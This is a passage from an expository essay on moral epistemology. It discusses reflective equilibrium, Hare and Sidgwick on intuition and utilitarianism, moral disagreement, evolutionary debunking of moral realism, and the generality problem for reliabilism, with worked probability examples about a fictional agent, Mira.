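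The argument allows her to do this, because Williamson has shown that she needs an ability to recognise wrongness, but not that the ability works better on a described poisoning than on an unspecified act with less than the best results. Someone who weighs duties can say, correctly, that people get far more practice with real cases than with unspecified ones. Someone who calculates results can say that self-interest and disgust are more likely to influence judgements about real cases. The regress argument doesn't favour either of them. It also doesn't show that the capacity is reliable, and Williamson grants that people can have unreliable recognitional capacities.

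Ross and Williamson both put particular cases before general principles, but they disagree about what people recognise in those cases. Ross thinks people see for certain only that a promise counts in favour of an act, whereas Williamson thinks they can often see that an act was wrong overall. He adds that people can then use their verdicts to test general principles, and use the principles to correct verdicts that look biased or anomalous. He does not say how to decide which to revise when a verdict and a principle conflict.

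### Adjusting principles and judgements together

The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a procedure for moving from intuitions about cases to general moral principles. McPherson (2012), in *Unifying Moral Methodology*, divides Rawls's early version, from 1951, into three stages. A person first collects her considered judgements about particular cases, those she holds steadily when she is calm and has nothing to gain. She then looks for general principles that would explain these judgements. Where the two conflict, she adjusts some of each until they fit. Rawls later called the result reflective equilibrium.

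Suppose Mira believes that people ought always to do the most good, that the promiser in Ross's example ought to keep his promise, and that keeping it would do one unit less good than breaking it. These beliefs can't all be true. She might give up the principle or limit it to cases where nobody has promised anything. She might also decide that her judgement about the promise came from a habit that makes no sense in such an artificial case. Under reflective equilibrium, she should make whichever change fits best with everything else she believes, and any belief is open to revision.

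Rawls came to think that fitting principles to judgements was not enough, and distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow kind, a person considers only her own judgements and the principles that fit them after minor corrections. In the wide kind, she also considers other plausible conceptions of morality and the reasonable arguments for and against each. Mira would therefore have to consider Singer's argument that her reaction to the footbridge comes from evolution, and Berker's reply to it. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979), Norman Daniels developed the idea by adding background theories to the judgements and principles, such as theories about what people are like and what morality does in a society. He wanted these theories to have some support independent of the judgements that the principles were supposed to fit.

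On this view, neither method can produce moral knowledge by itself. Mira can compare the result of a calculation with her sense of her duties, and either may lead her to revise the other.

Reflective equilibrium leaves open how much weight intuitions should get. McPherson reports Huemer's complaint that philosophers now use the term for almost any attempt to make conflicting beliefs coherent. McPherson argues that the weight intuitions should get depends partly on what moral facts are. Richard Boyd thinks that words such as "good" refer to whatever natural properties causally regulate people's use of them. If so, intuitions about goodness matter about as much as intuitions about water matter in chemistry. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit think that everyday moral commonplaces help to fix what the words mean, which would make those commonplaces much more likely to be true. Rawls had hoped that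 people could do moral theory without settling such questions. McPherson replies that the wide version won't allow this, because the reasonable arguments a person has to consider may include one about the nature of moral facts.

### Calculation as a test of everyday rules

R. M. Hare, a British utilitarian, objected to this procedure because he thought a theory made to fit people's considered judgements only restates what they already think. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple rules that they learned when young, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, and they feel bad about breaking them. At the critical level, they work out which rules it would be best for people to have, and what to do when two rules conflict. Hare contrasted an imaginary archangel, who has unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses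 and can think critically all the time, with a "prole" who can only follow intuitions, and he held that real people can do a little of both.

Some invented figures show how critical thinking can support a rule against calculating. Suppose Mira makes 100 promises. Breaking the promise would do 10 units more good in five cases and 10 units less in the other 95. If she decides each case by estimating outcomes, she will be tempted to overestimate the good of whatever she would rather do. Say she breaks 20 promises, rightly in four cases and wrongly in 16. Compared with keeping all 100, the result is

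4 × 10 − 16 × 10 = −120 units.

She would do better to keep her promises without calculating. The archangel would break exactly five of them and gain 50 units.

Hare can therefore explain why Ross's example seems so convincing without accepting that the intuition is true. A good upbringing gives people a strong reluctance to break promises, which persists even when a philosopher stipulates that breaking one would do a single extra unit of good. But Hare thinks intuitions suited to ordinary life are a poor guide to such cases, and that the archangel would break the promise. Ross would object that Hare is dismissing something Ross knows to be true.

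Hare thought that critical thinking could do without intuitions. He tried to derive his utilitarianism from the logic of moral words and facts about what people prefer. Someone who says that Mira ought to stop for the cyclist must be willing to say the same about any exactly similar case, including one where she is the cyclist. Hare argued that a person who fully imagines being everyone affected will end up giving equal weight to all their preferences. Many critics think that this argument relies at some point on a moral commitment to impartiality. If they are right, Hare's critical thinking does rely on an intuition, and it is roughly Singer's. Hare's view is also hard to use in defence of moral knowledge, because he held that moral statements are more like commands than like descriptions.

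Sidgwick tried to bring intuition and utilitarianism closer together. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he examined common-sense morality at length, duty by duty, rather than dismissing it. Bedke lists four conditions that Sidgwick thought an apparently self-evident principle must meet to have the highest certainty people can attain. The principle must be clear and precise, careful reflection must confirm that it is self-evident, it must be consistent with the other principles a person accepts as self-evident, and other people, or at least experts, must not deny it. Sidgwick warned that people easily mistake impulses, vague feelings and familiar opinions for intuitions.

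Sidgwick thought that common-sense rules usually fail to meet these conditions. "Keep your promises" looks clear until someone asks about a promise obtained by fraud, or one that would now harm the person who received it. People become unsure or disagree about such cases, and he observed that they then tend to ask what effects keeping the promise would have. He concluded that common-sense morality is already utilitarian, though imperfectly and largely unconsciously, because its rules and the exceptions people make to them mostly promote happiness. Utilitarianism could therefore explain why the rules are roughly right and settle the cases where they are vague or conflict.

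This is a more attractive argument for utilitarianism than telling people to ignore their sense of duty. But Ross could accept nearly everything Sidgwick noticed. He agreed that the tendency to promote the general good is one of the main things that make acts right, so he would also expect people to think about effects when a promise is doubtful. The two accounts disagree about cases like the promise between two dying men, where there are no effects on trust.

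Sidgwick's fourth condition also causes trouble for his own principle. He thought it self-evident that people are rationally bound to aim at the good generally, not just at part of it. Ross, who was certainly an expert, could accept this as one duty among several, but thirty years after Sidgwick's death he denied that it describes the whole of morality. Utilitarians deny Ross's principles just as firmly, so neither side has the highest certainty by Sidgwick's standard. Audi would add that one side may still know its principle, because a rational person can fail to see a self-evident truth.

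### When the starting points are wrong

A set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. A slaveholder could have had calm, steady judgements about who may own whom, principles of property and natural rank that explained those judgements, and theories of human nature that supported the principles. Removing the few inconsistencies would have brought him into narrow reflective equilibrium but no closer to the truth.

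Some invented figures make the difficulty clearer. Suppose that Mira judges three cases that are alike in every important respect. Each judgement is right seven times in ten, and her errors are independent. She sees that the cases should have the same answer, so she adopts whichever verdict most of her judgements support. The chance that this verdict is right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Making her judgements consistent has helped. But if each judgement were right only four times in ten, the same procedure would give

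0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352,

which is worse than before. Coherence makes good judgements better and bad ones worse, and from the inside the two improvements feel the same.

Wide reflective equilibrium gives the slaveholder more chances to notice his mistake, since he would have to consider the abolitionists' arguments and any evidence against his theories of human nature. McPherson mentions this as an advantage of the wide version, which lets people object that a moral view rests on bias or ideology. But the slaveholder also has to judge which of these arguments are reasonable, and he may judge badly. Daniels accepted that we can explain why observation is reliable but have no comparable explanation for considered moral judgements. He thought it premature to demand one before people have a well-developed moral theory, because scientists also needed some theory to explain why their observations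 could be trusted. His request for patience is fair, but it leaves people relying on moral judgements without an explanation of why they should be trusted.

Ross faces the same objection. He regarded "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, and he thought people should reject one of these convictions only when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. Many thoughtful and well-educated people once defended slavery. Ross could reply that their defence of slavery conflicted with better convictions that they failed to apply, such as that it is wrong to injure innocent people. This reply is plausible for slavery, but it assumes that people already held the better convictions.

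The advantage of Hare's method here is that a slave's suffering is a fact, which anyone who gives equal weight to everyone's preferences has to count, whatever his neighbours think about rank. But the slaveholder will count it equally only if he accepts impartiality, and Sidgwick's comparison with common sense would have given him little reason to, because his society's common sense included the view that slavery was acceptable.

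### What agreement adds

Mira might hope for better evidence when two methods reach the same verdict. Suppose she uses both on a series of yes-or-no questions. One method is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. Before she uses either, yes and no are equally likely, and the errors of one method are independent of the errors of the other. Both are right with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and both are wrong with a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. When they agree, they must be either both right or both wrong, so the chance that they are right is

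0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.06) ≈ 0.90.

Two rather ordinary methods have given her a verdict she can trust more than either alone.

The result depends on each of the assumptions. If there were three possible answers, and each method's errors fell equally on the two wrong ones, the methods would give the same wrong answer only half the time that both were wrong, and their agreement would be right about 95 per cent of the time. The starting odds can matter more. Suppose that only one act in ten of some kind is wrong, and that both methods are as accurate about wrong acts as about permissible ones. When both condemn an act, the chance that it is wrong is

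(0.1 × 0.56) ÷ (0.1 × 0.56 + 0.9 × 0.06) ≈ 0.51.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. In the table, the two methods remain 80 and 70 per cent accurate, and only how often they are wrong together changes. Yes and no are again equally likely.

| Both wrong, out of 100 | Both right, out of 100 | Chance that they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 56 | 0.90 |
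| 12 | 62 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 70 | 0.78 |

If the methods' errors are independent, both are wrong on six questions. If both are wrong on 12, their agreement is only slightly better evidence than the verdict of the 80 per cent method alone. In the last row, the weaker method makes every mistake that the stronger one makes and ten more. Their agreement is then slightly worse evidence than the stronger method's verdict alone, because the stronger method is right on all ten questions where they disagree.

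Calculating outcomes and weighing duties are bound to share some mistakes, because they share some of their inputs. Bedke discusses people who disagree about boiling lobsters alive because they disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. Suppose lobsters do feel pain and Mira believes they don't. She will leave their pain out when she calculates outcomes, and she will also see no duty not to injure them. She will conclude by both methods that boiling them is permissible, because of the same mistake. A mistaken intuition about value has the same effect. If she grew up thinking that the suffering of foreigners hardly matters, she will give it little weight both when she calculates outcomes and when she considers her duties.

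The cyclist is a better case for her. Both methods rely on the belief that his injury is bad, so their agreement gives her no further reason to believe it. Their agreement does give her some protection against errors that are likely with only one of the methods, such as overestimating how much she can help or forgetting that she has promised to be somewhere else.

People who aim for reflective equilibrium can also remove the independence between their methods. If Mira changes the value she assigns to a broken promise until her calculations agree with her sense of duty, they will agree whether or not her sense of duty was right. Her adjustments may still be improvements, but she can't count the resulting agreement as a second reason to trust either method. Similarly, people have long praised and taught common-sense rules partly because of their effects, so Sidgwick's finding that these rules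 tend to promote happiness is less impressive than it would be if the rules had developed independently of those effects.

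## The view that conflict between methods leaves no moral knowledge

When two methods of moral judgement disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Moral sceptics, who deny that anyone has moral knowledge, can use this disagreement against both methods. But the argument applies only to verdicts on which the methods differ. If the methods have independent errors, their agreement on a verdict is evidence that it is right. A sceptic who wants to challenge the shared verdicts therefore needs another argument, usually about where moral beliefs come from.

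### How much error a disagreement proves

Two methods that disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, each with one true answer, make at least 30 mistakes between them. They may also be wrong together on questions where they agree. In general, if e₁ and e₂ are the two methods' error rates, d is the share of questions on which they disagree, and b is the share on which both are wrong, then

e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b.

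Since b can't be negative, the two error rates must add up to at least d. The average reliability of the two methods is therefore at most 1 − d/2, which is 85 per cent in this example, and it is below that if the methods share any mistakes.

Williamson accepts that the extent of moral disagreement limits how reliable people can be about morality. But we can infer very little about either method from this limit. In all three rows of this table, the methods disagree on 30 questions in 100.

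| Calculation is right | Weighing duties is right | Both are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 70 times in 70 |
| 85 | 85 | 70 times in 70 |
| 65 | 65 | 50 times in 70 |

In the first row, calculation is always right, and someone who uses it could perhaps know the answer to every question. In the second, each method makes 15 mistakes, but people can rely on any verdict the two share. Only the third row supports the sceptic's view much, and its extra mistakes are on questions where the methods agree, so nobody could find them by counting disagreements. Even if two methods disagreed on every question, their average reliability would be exactly 50 per cent, because one of them would be right each time.

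Nobody knows how common moral disagreement is. Williamson warns that a survey of it can easily pick out the worst cases. Somebody somewhere probably denies any given moral belief, but that is true of beliefs about other subjects too. He thinks disputes about evolution are no more likely to end than disputes about abortion. People also notice disagreement more than agreement, because people express it more loudly.

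### Not knowing which side is wrong

Mira could accept all of this and suppose that the other side makes most of the mistakes. The sceptic will ask what entitles her to suppose so. Sidgwick included agreement among experts in his tests for self-evident principles. He thought that if one person's judgement conflicts with another's, and she has no more reason to suspect a mistake in the other person's mind than in her own, she must become neutral between the two judgements, at least for a time.

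The advice to suspend judgement when equally reliable people disagree is sensible for spelling. In an example from Seminar's *Persistent disagreement*, Fred and George know they are equally good spellers, but Fred is sure the word is "ignomineous" and George believes it is "ignominious". They should probably both suspend judgement and look in a dictionary.

In 2008 Sarah McGrath argued that people are in Fred's position on many moral questions, but without a dictionary. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, sets out her argument, which concerns beliefs about the moral questions that philosophers and the public hotly dispute. It runs roughly as follows:

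1. Other people deny these beliefs, and the believer has no more reason to suspect a mistake in them than in herself.
2. A belief in that position is not knowledge.
3. So beliefs about hotly disputed moral questions are not knowledge.

The first premise would be false if people could identify moral experts. Much of the public rejects evolution, but biologists agree about it, and someone who knows this has good reason to think the public is mistaken. McGrath argues that morality is different because there is no independent check, free from serious dispute, on who gets moral questions right. Philosophers still disagree about these questions after long study, and so do the people whom different traditions admire as wise. McGrath allows that there may be moral experts, but thinks that nobody, including the experts themselves, can now identify them.

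Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who compared intuitions to thermometers, some of which are faulty, reached a related conclusion in *Moral Skepticisms* (2006). He held that a moral belief needs support from other beliefs when people disagree about it. Such support is hard to find in a dispute between methods. Someone who judges by calculating consequences can support her verdict on Ross's promise with the principle that people ought to do the most good, but Ross denies that principle too.

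### Disagreement with a worse judge

George's opinion matters to Fred because George spells as well as he does. A child of six who disagreed with Fred would give him little reason to doubt himself. Suppose that Mira is right about 90 per cent of some range of yes-or-no moral questions and her colleague about 60 per cent, that their errors are independent, and that yes and no are equally likely. When they disagree, the chance that Mira is the one who is right is

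(0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.86.

The disagreement has hardly changed how much Mira should trust her verdict, and if she knew the answer before, she may well still know it. But this depends on her being much more reliable than her colleague. If he were right 85 per cent of the time, the chance that she was right would fall to about 0.61, and if he were as reliable as she is, it would be 0.5.

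McGrath can reply that Mira doesn't know these percentages. An externalist may answer that she doesn't need to, because what matters is how reliable she actually is. That doesn't settle the matter, because many externalists accept that someone can lose knowledge by getting evidence against what they believe, even if the evidence is misleading. Disagreement with someone who seems just as competent is at least some evidence of a mistake, so it would help Mira to have a reason to think the other side is less reliable.

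People sometimes do have such a reason. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that McGrath's key premise lacks adequate support and is probably false. In his example, which Sherman quotes, abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' moral judgement. They didn't need a list of moral truths to see this, because financial interests also distort judgement about other things. McGrath accepted the example, but asked whether there is any moral controversy today in which one side clearly depends on bias, false information or bad arguments. Sherman suggests there are at least two, over same-sex marriage and equality between men and women.

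It is harder to find a reason of this kind to prefer one method to another. Mira can distrust someone who calculates outcomes and always finds that the best one profits him, but she can equally distrust someone who discovers a duty of gratitude whenever his friends apply for a job. These are reasons to distrust particular people or verdicts, and they apply to users of both methods.

Sherman also shows that giving everyone's moral opinion equal weight would not always make people more modest. He cites a 2014 Gallup poll in which Americans were almost evenly divided about abortion and doctor-assisted suicide, so anyone who counted them all as equals would more or less have to suspend judgement on both. But a large majority thought human cloning was wrong. Sherman tentatively sees nothing inherently wrong with it, yet if he gave everyone's opinion equal weight, he would have to become confident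 that it is wrong.

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose that 100 people each judge an act independently, that each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and that before they judge it, the act is as likely to be wrong as not. If 60 of them condemn it and 40 don't, the odds that it is wrong are

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)²⁰ ≈ 3,325 to 1.

A fairly close vote would almost settle the question. A real vote is much weaker evidence, because people learn their moral opinions from each other. Still, a sceptic who relies on equal weight can't expect it to produce doubt in every case.

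It could also produce some alarming beliefs. Sherman discusses Killoren's suggestion that, if people in the past count equally, most of those who have considered slavery may have found it acceptable. Sherman replies that defenders of slavery in the American South relied on widespread false beliefs about race. He adds that people who accepted slavery may usually have been a minority, because surviving opinions come mostly from powerful people, who were also the most likely to benefit from slavery. The first reply gives some people's opinions less weight than others'. The second weights opinions equally, but it makes confidence that slavery is wrong depend on a count of past opinions that nobody can now carry out.

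McGrath's argument also applies only to disputed beliefs, and hardly anybody thinks that Mira should leave the injured cyclist in the road. She may be unsure whether to trust calculation or her sense of duty, but both lead to the conclusion that she should stop. If she knows that at least one of them is right in this case, she can know that she should stop without knowing which one is right. A sceptic who denies that she knows this has to argue that both methods could be wrong together.

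### Evolution and moral belief as a whole

Singer and Greene use evolution to cast doubt on some moral beliefs and spare others. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) extends this challenge to all beliefs about what is valuable and what people have reason to do. Street's target is realism, the view that some truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes, including those people would have after reflection.

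Street begins by noting that people in very different societies believe that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return kindness with kindness. They could have held the opposite beliefs, but creatures who saw a cliff's danger as a reason to approach it, or kinship as a reason to attack someone, would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to protect their young and to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them.

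She thinks that natural selection affected people's moral beliefs indirectly. It shaped simpler tendencies, such as feeling that a crying child calls for help, and these strongly influenced the beliefs people later formed. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might have felt that killing another male's young was sometimes called for, and their considered moral beliefs would probably have been very different.

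A realist then has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the truth about value. If they are unrelated to it, Street compares people to sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides decide their course. They might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. A realist can reply that people are able to reflect on their values and correct them. Street answers that people always judge some values by relying on others, so if evolution has distorted most of the values they start with, they are using mostly distorted values to make the corrections.

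The realist could say instead that evolution favoured true beliefs about value because they helped people to survive. Street calls this the tracking account and compares it with the adaptive link account, on which these beliefs helped people to survive by making them behave in useful ways. A parent who believes that her child's hunger is a reason to feed him will feed him, which makes him more likely to survive. This explains why the belief spread without assuming that it is true or false, just as we can explain why people pull their hands away from hot surfaces without calling the reflex true or false. Street thinks the adaptive link account is clearly the better scientific explanation.

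Street finds it implausible that people have no moral knowledge, and therefore rejects realism. If truths about value depend on people's attitudes, it is no mystery that people can discover those truths, even though their attitudes evolved. But a realist who accepts the rest of her argument is left with scepticism.

Richard Joyce drew a sceptical conclusion more directly in *The Evolution of Morality*, which also appeared in 2006. He imagines someone who learns that she believes Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because somebody slipped her a pill that causes this belief. Napoleon did lose, but she should stop believing it until she finds evidence for it. Joyce thinks the evolutionary explanation of moral beliefs puts people in a similar position, since it accounts for those beliefs without assuming that any of them are true.

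An argument this general is as much a threat to calculating outcomes as to weighing duties, since both rely on the belief that suffering is bad. The two methods may therefore both be mistaken about the cyclist, even though they agree.

### An unexplained correlation

David Enoch, a realist, thinks the real difficulty is more general than the one evolution raises. Lutz quotes his version in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*. Realists think that many of people's moral beliefs are true, so those beliefs match the moral truths to a considerable extent. Such a match normally has an explanation. But on Enoch's kind of realism, believing that something is wrong does not make it wrong, and basic moral truths have no causes or effects, so they can't make people believe them. Without either explanation, the match looks like an enormous coincidence.

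Hartry Field had raised the same difficulty about numbers, which don't cause beliefs either. He compared mathematicians to someone who claims that nearly all their beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are true, although nothing connects those beliefs with what happens there. Schechter, in *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*, is tempted by realism, but he considers this kind of argument by far the most pressing of the five he examines.

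Enoch's own solution is to look for something that explains both the beliefs and their truth. Korman and Locke, in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, illustrate this kind of reply with the belief that it is good to feed one's children. Survival is good, and feeding children helps them survive, so feeding them is good and could not easily have failed to be. Natural selection favours parents who believe this, so people could not easily have failed to believe it. The belief is therefore true and could not easily have been false, although neither the belief nor the moral fact produced the other.

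The reply begins by assuming that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question. Korman and Locke allow this, because nobody could defend eyesight or memory without relying on that same faculty at some point. Their objection is that the realist has admitted that moral facts play no part in explaining his moral beliefs, and they think that anyone who admits this loses the right to assume that survival is good. They compare him to someone who uses a toy fortune-telling ball to find out who is in love with her. When she learns that the answers have nothing to do with anybody's feelings, she should give up the beliefs she got from the ball, and she can't then use those beliefs to prove that it is accurate. Korman and Locke conclude that realists should look for a way in which moral facts do explain moral beliefs. Williamson thinks this is possible, and sees no good reason to deny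 that an act's wrongness can cause someone to believe that it is wrong.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, questions both how far evolution has shaped moral beliefs and how much that would matter. Some moral beliefs don't seem useful for survival, such as the belief that people should care about distant strangers, future generations and small animals. If these beliefs have another source, people can use them to check the rest. A sceptic may say that they are by-products of sympathy, which was useful. Shafer-Landau agrees that this is possible but thinks sceptics must show it for each such belief. If they insist that every belief has an evolutionary explanation, even without evidence of one, their claim becomes impossible to test.

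Shafer-Landau then considers the claim that it would be a coincidence if evolution had led people to the moral truth. One way to understand this claim is in terms of odds. Twenty yes-or-no moral questions have 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible sets of answers. If people may not assume that any answer is more likely than its opposite, the chance that evolution has given them the correct set is less than one in a million. But twenty yes-or-no questions about what is in the room have just as many possible sets of answers. If people may not rely on anything they see while they test their eyesight, they have no reason to trust their eyes. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, and he thinks that whatever allows people to trust their eyes at the start should also allow them to trust some of their moral beliefs.

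Dogramaci (2016), in *Explaining Our Moral Reliability*, suspects that sceptics can find a relevant difference between moral judgement and eyesight. Biologists have to use their eyes to explain why eyesight is reliable, but they may need only a few observations, such as of fossils, and those don't imply that most of what people see is real. He thinks induction, reasoning from what people have observed to what they have not, is a better comparison.

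Dogramaci starts with a simple evolutionary explanation of why moral beliefs are reliable. Our ancestors' way of forming moral beliefs helped them to survive, so it was reliable for them, and if it was reliable for them, it is reliable for us. Sceptics will challenge the step from survival to reliability. They say the only way to defend it is to claim that beliefs in favour of preserving life are mostly true. But that claim, they argue, more or less contains the whole of ordinary morality, so anyone who relies on it has explained nothing. Dogramaci grants this objection for the sake of argument.

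Dogramaci then gives the corresponding explanation for induction. Our ancestors' way of making predictions helped them to survive. If so, it was reliable for them, since people who made bad predictions about poisonous berries died. If it was reliable for them, it is reliable for us. Here the third step is the weak one, because berries that poisoned our ancestors will poison us only if nature continues as before, and the only reason to expect that is induction. The claim that nature will continue as before also implies that most of our inductive conclusions are true, so this explanation is as circular as the moral one. Since it would be absurd to give up induction, Dogramaci concludes that either people don't need a non-circular explanation of why a method is reliable, or one of these explanations is good enough.

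He admits that the assumption about nature may be more plausible than the one about morality, and that some philosophers will therefore trust induction but not morality. The comparison still seems to be an adequate reply to anyone who demands a non-circular explanation before trusting any moral belief. It is less useful for choosing between moral methods. Practically everybody reasons by induction, and no competent group expects the future to be unlike the past, whereas calculating outcomes has a serious rival. If people may trust their basic ways of forming moral beliefs until they find a reason not to, Mira may trust her belief that the cyclist's pain is bad. But when she considers Ross's promise, she has a reason for doubt that she never has about berries, because other careful people start from different beliefs.

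### Reliable in one place

Williamson offers another way to defend disputed verdicts. On his view, knowledge requires only local reliability, which is reliability about cases similar to the one in question. He imagines two societies, S and S*. Everyone in S thinks that acts of a certain type are wrong everywhere, while everyone in S* thinks they are right everywhere. In fact these acts are wrong in S and right in S*, perhaps because a gesture that is offensive in one society is harmless in the other.

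Suppose that there are 50 such acts in each society, and that everyone judges all 100. The two societies disagree about every act, so their average reliability can't be more than 50 per cent. But each society is right about all 50 acts at home and wrong about all 50 abroad. Williamson thinks that both may have plenty of moral knowledge about acts at home, which they understand better.

The two methods could be related in the same way. If each is right on 15 of the 30 questions they dispute, weighing duties might be right on all 15 that concern friends and promises, and calculation on all 15 that concern public health. Someone who weighed duties could then know what she owed a friend, and someone who calculated could know which vaccine a government ought to buy, although in each case someone using the other method would wrongly disagree.

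This is only a possibility, and the generality problem makes it easy to abuse, since any method is perfectly reliable about the questions it happens to get right. A group of cases is useful only if someone can pick it out without first knowing the answers, and if the method could not easily have gone wrong within it. People also cannot assume that they are best at judging the cases they know best. Williamson notes that each society might be blind to its own faults and quick to see those of its neighbours. Someone with long practice at keeping promises may be a good judge of them, or may have become so attached to promises that she overrates them.

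Local reliability also allows at most one side to have knowledge when two sides disagree about a single act. In Williamson's example, nobody has to be wrong about acts at home, because the acts in S are different from those in S*. Ross and his utilitarian opponent disagree about the same promise, so one of them is wrong. If Ross is right and could not easily have been wrong in similar cases, he may know that the promiser ought to keep the promise, but the utilitarian does not know that the promiser ought to break it.

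Whether the reliable side keeps its knowledge after hearing from the other depends on McGrath's argument. Ross could be reliable about promises without knowing that he is, and a utilitarian who is unreliable about them may feel equally sure. The abolitionists could explain their opponents' views by the money those opponents made from slavery. Ross and the utilitarians had nothing to gain from their answers about the promise, so neither side can explain the other's answer by self-interest.

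## Whether the reliability of a moral method can be tested

People can measure a weather forecaster's reliability by counting how many of her forecasts are correct over a few hundred days, because everybody can see whether it rains. They cannot use the same method to find out whether Ross or his utilitarian opponent was the better judge of promises, because nothing that happens after Mira keeps a promise shows that she ought to have kept it. Even if later events did show this, people would still have to decide which of Mira's verdicts to count together.

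### The missing answer key

Suppose Mira gives 100 moral verdicts by weighing duties. To find out how many are true, an examiner needs an answer key. If he writes it by weighing duties much as Mira does, her verdicts will nearly always match it, whether or not the method is reliable. If he writes it by calculating outcomes, he will learn only how often the two methods agree. The rate of agreement would be her success rate if calculation were always right, but he has no answer key for checking calculation either.

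The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar mistake, using an example by Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge says, without any reason to think it accurate. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full, and so that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. A gauge stuck on "full" would also have passed her test. Some philosophers think her mistake is to use a test that could never have counted against the gauge.

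This diagnosis is helpful because some circularity is unavoidable, even in checking eyesight, but people who check their eyes can still get a bad result. Someone who reads a distant house number as 8, then walks up to the door and sees a 3, has learned by looking that she sees badly at that distance. A moral method can fail a similar test. The examiner could give Mira the same case twice, a month apart and with the names changed. If she calls the act wrong the first time and permissible the second, he can tell without an answer key that one of her verdicts is false.

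### Which verdicts to count together

Now suppose an oracle gives the examiner a perfect answer key. He marks Mira's verdicts against it and sorts them by whether she had met that kind of case before.

| Cases | Verdicts | True verdicts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Novel | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 84 | 84% |

Mira then weighs duties to reach a verdict on another novel case. She is right 84 per cent of the time when she weighs duties, but only 40 per cent of the time when she weighs duties in a novel case. Both descriptions of her method are accurate, but she can know what she ought to do only if the 84 per cent figure is the one that matters.

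This is the generality problem. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, call reliabilism "radically incomplete" until somebody says which type of process has to be reliable. The type chosen can be too broad or too narrow. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, illustrates both mistakes with a man named Jones who reads in the local newspaper that he has won the lottery. "Reading" is too broad, because people read many things that aren't true. The type whose only member is Jones's forming this belief on this day is too narrow, because it is perfectly reliable if he won and perfectly unreliable if he didn't.

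In 2004 James Beebe proposed a rule meant to avoid both mistakes. All the members of a type must solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, using the same sort of cognitive system. The relevant type is the broadest one that meets this condition and can't be divided into parts with different success rates. Wednesday isn't part of the type, because judging on a Wednesday doesn't affect how often people are right. Mira's 100 verdicts are too mixed to count as one type, since novelty does affect how often she is right. If nothing else made a difference, the rule would give her new verdict a reliability of 40 per cent.

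However, some other factor always makes a difference to the success rate. Dutant and Olsson (2013) point out in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that Beebe's rule either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same thing as truth. The examiner could divide Mira's verdicts into the 84 true ones, with a success rate of 100 per cent, and the 16 false ones, with a success rate of 0 per cent. No further division of either group would produce parts with different success rates. Every true verdict, including the lucky guesses, would then come from a perfectly reliable process.

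Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, adds a condition to prevent this. A narrower type counts only if its members differ from the rest in the problem they solve, the procedure they use or the system that carries it out. Being true is not such a difference, but novelty may be, depending on how Mira thinks. If she settles routine cases by remembering what she decided last time, and weighs duties only in novel ones, she uses two procedures, and Kampa's rule separates the 95 per cent from the 40 per cent. If she goes through the same steps in both, it is less clear whether novelty counts. Kampa distinguishes problems partly by their inputs, and a novel case has unusual inputs. But no two cases have quite the same inputs, and if every difference counted, the types would shrink towards single cases again. Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the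 Generality Problem*, presents a dilemma along these lines. On one reading Kampa's types are far too narrow, and on the other it is unclear what reliabilism implies about anyone's beliefs.

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons accepts narrow types. He uses "algorithm" to mean a detailed procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and "parameter" to mean a psychological variable that systematically affects how the procedure runs. For him, the relevant type is the complete algorithm plus the value of every parameter that made a causal difference. For a belief about a tree outside the window, the parameters might include the light and how the person distributed their attention. For Mira's verdicts, they might include how familiar the case was and how many duties she had to keep in mind.

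This fits the table well, but it complicates comparisons between moral methods. Lyons says that his types are far removed from the ones people ordinarily talk about. "Weighing duties" and "calculating outcomes" are ordinary labels, and on his view each probably covers many processes that differ greatly in reliability. If so, which of the two is more reliable may depend on which processes are compared.

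Olsson prefers to start from ordinary labels. In research by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people naming an object nearly always chose the same middle-level word, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a later study by Martin Jönsson, who showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions. The viewers tended to choose the same verbs to describe how each character reached a conclusion, and the characters whose methods they thought reliable were mostly the ones whose beliefs they thought justified. This is good evidence about what people mean when they call a belief justified. But people who watched Mira would probably say that she "weighed it up", without mentioning whether the case was novel. Anyone who then assumed that her novel verdicts were right 84 per cent of the time would greatly overestimate their reliability.

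The best description to use when testing a method is surely the one that best predicts which verdicts will be true. But this doesn't provide the figures in the table, which came from an oracle.

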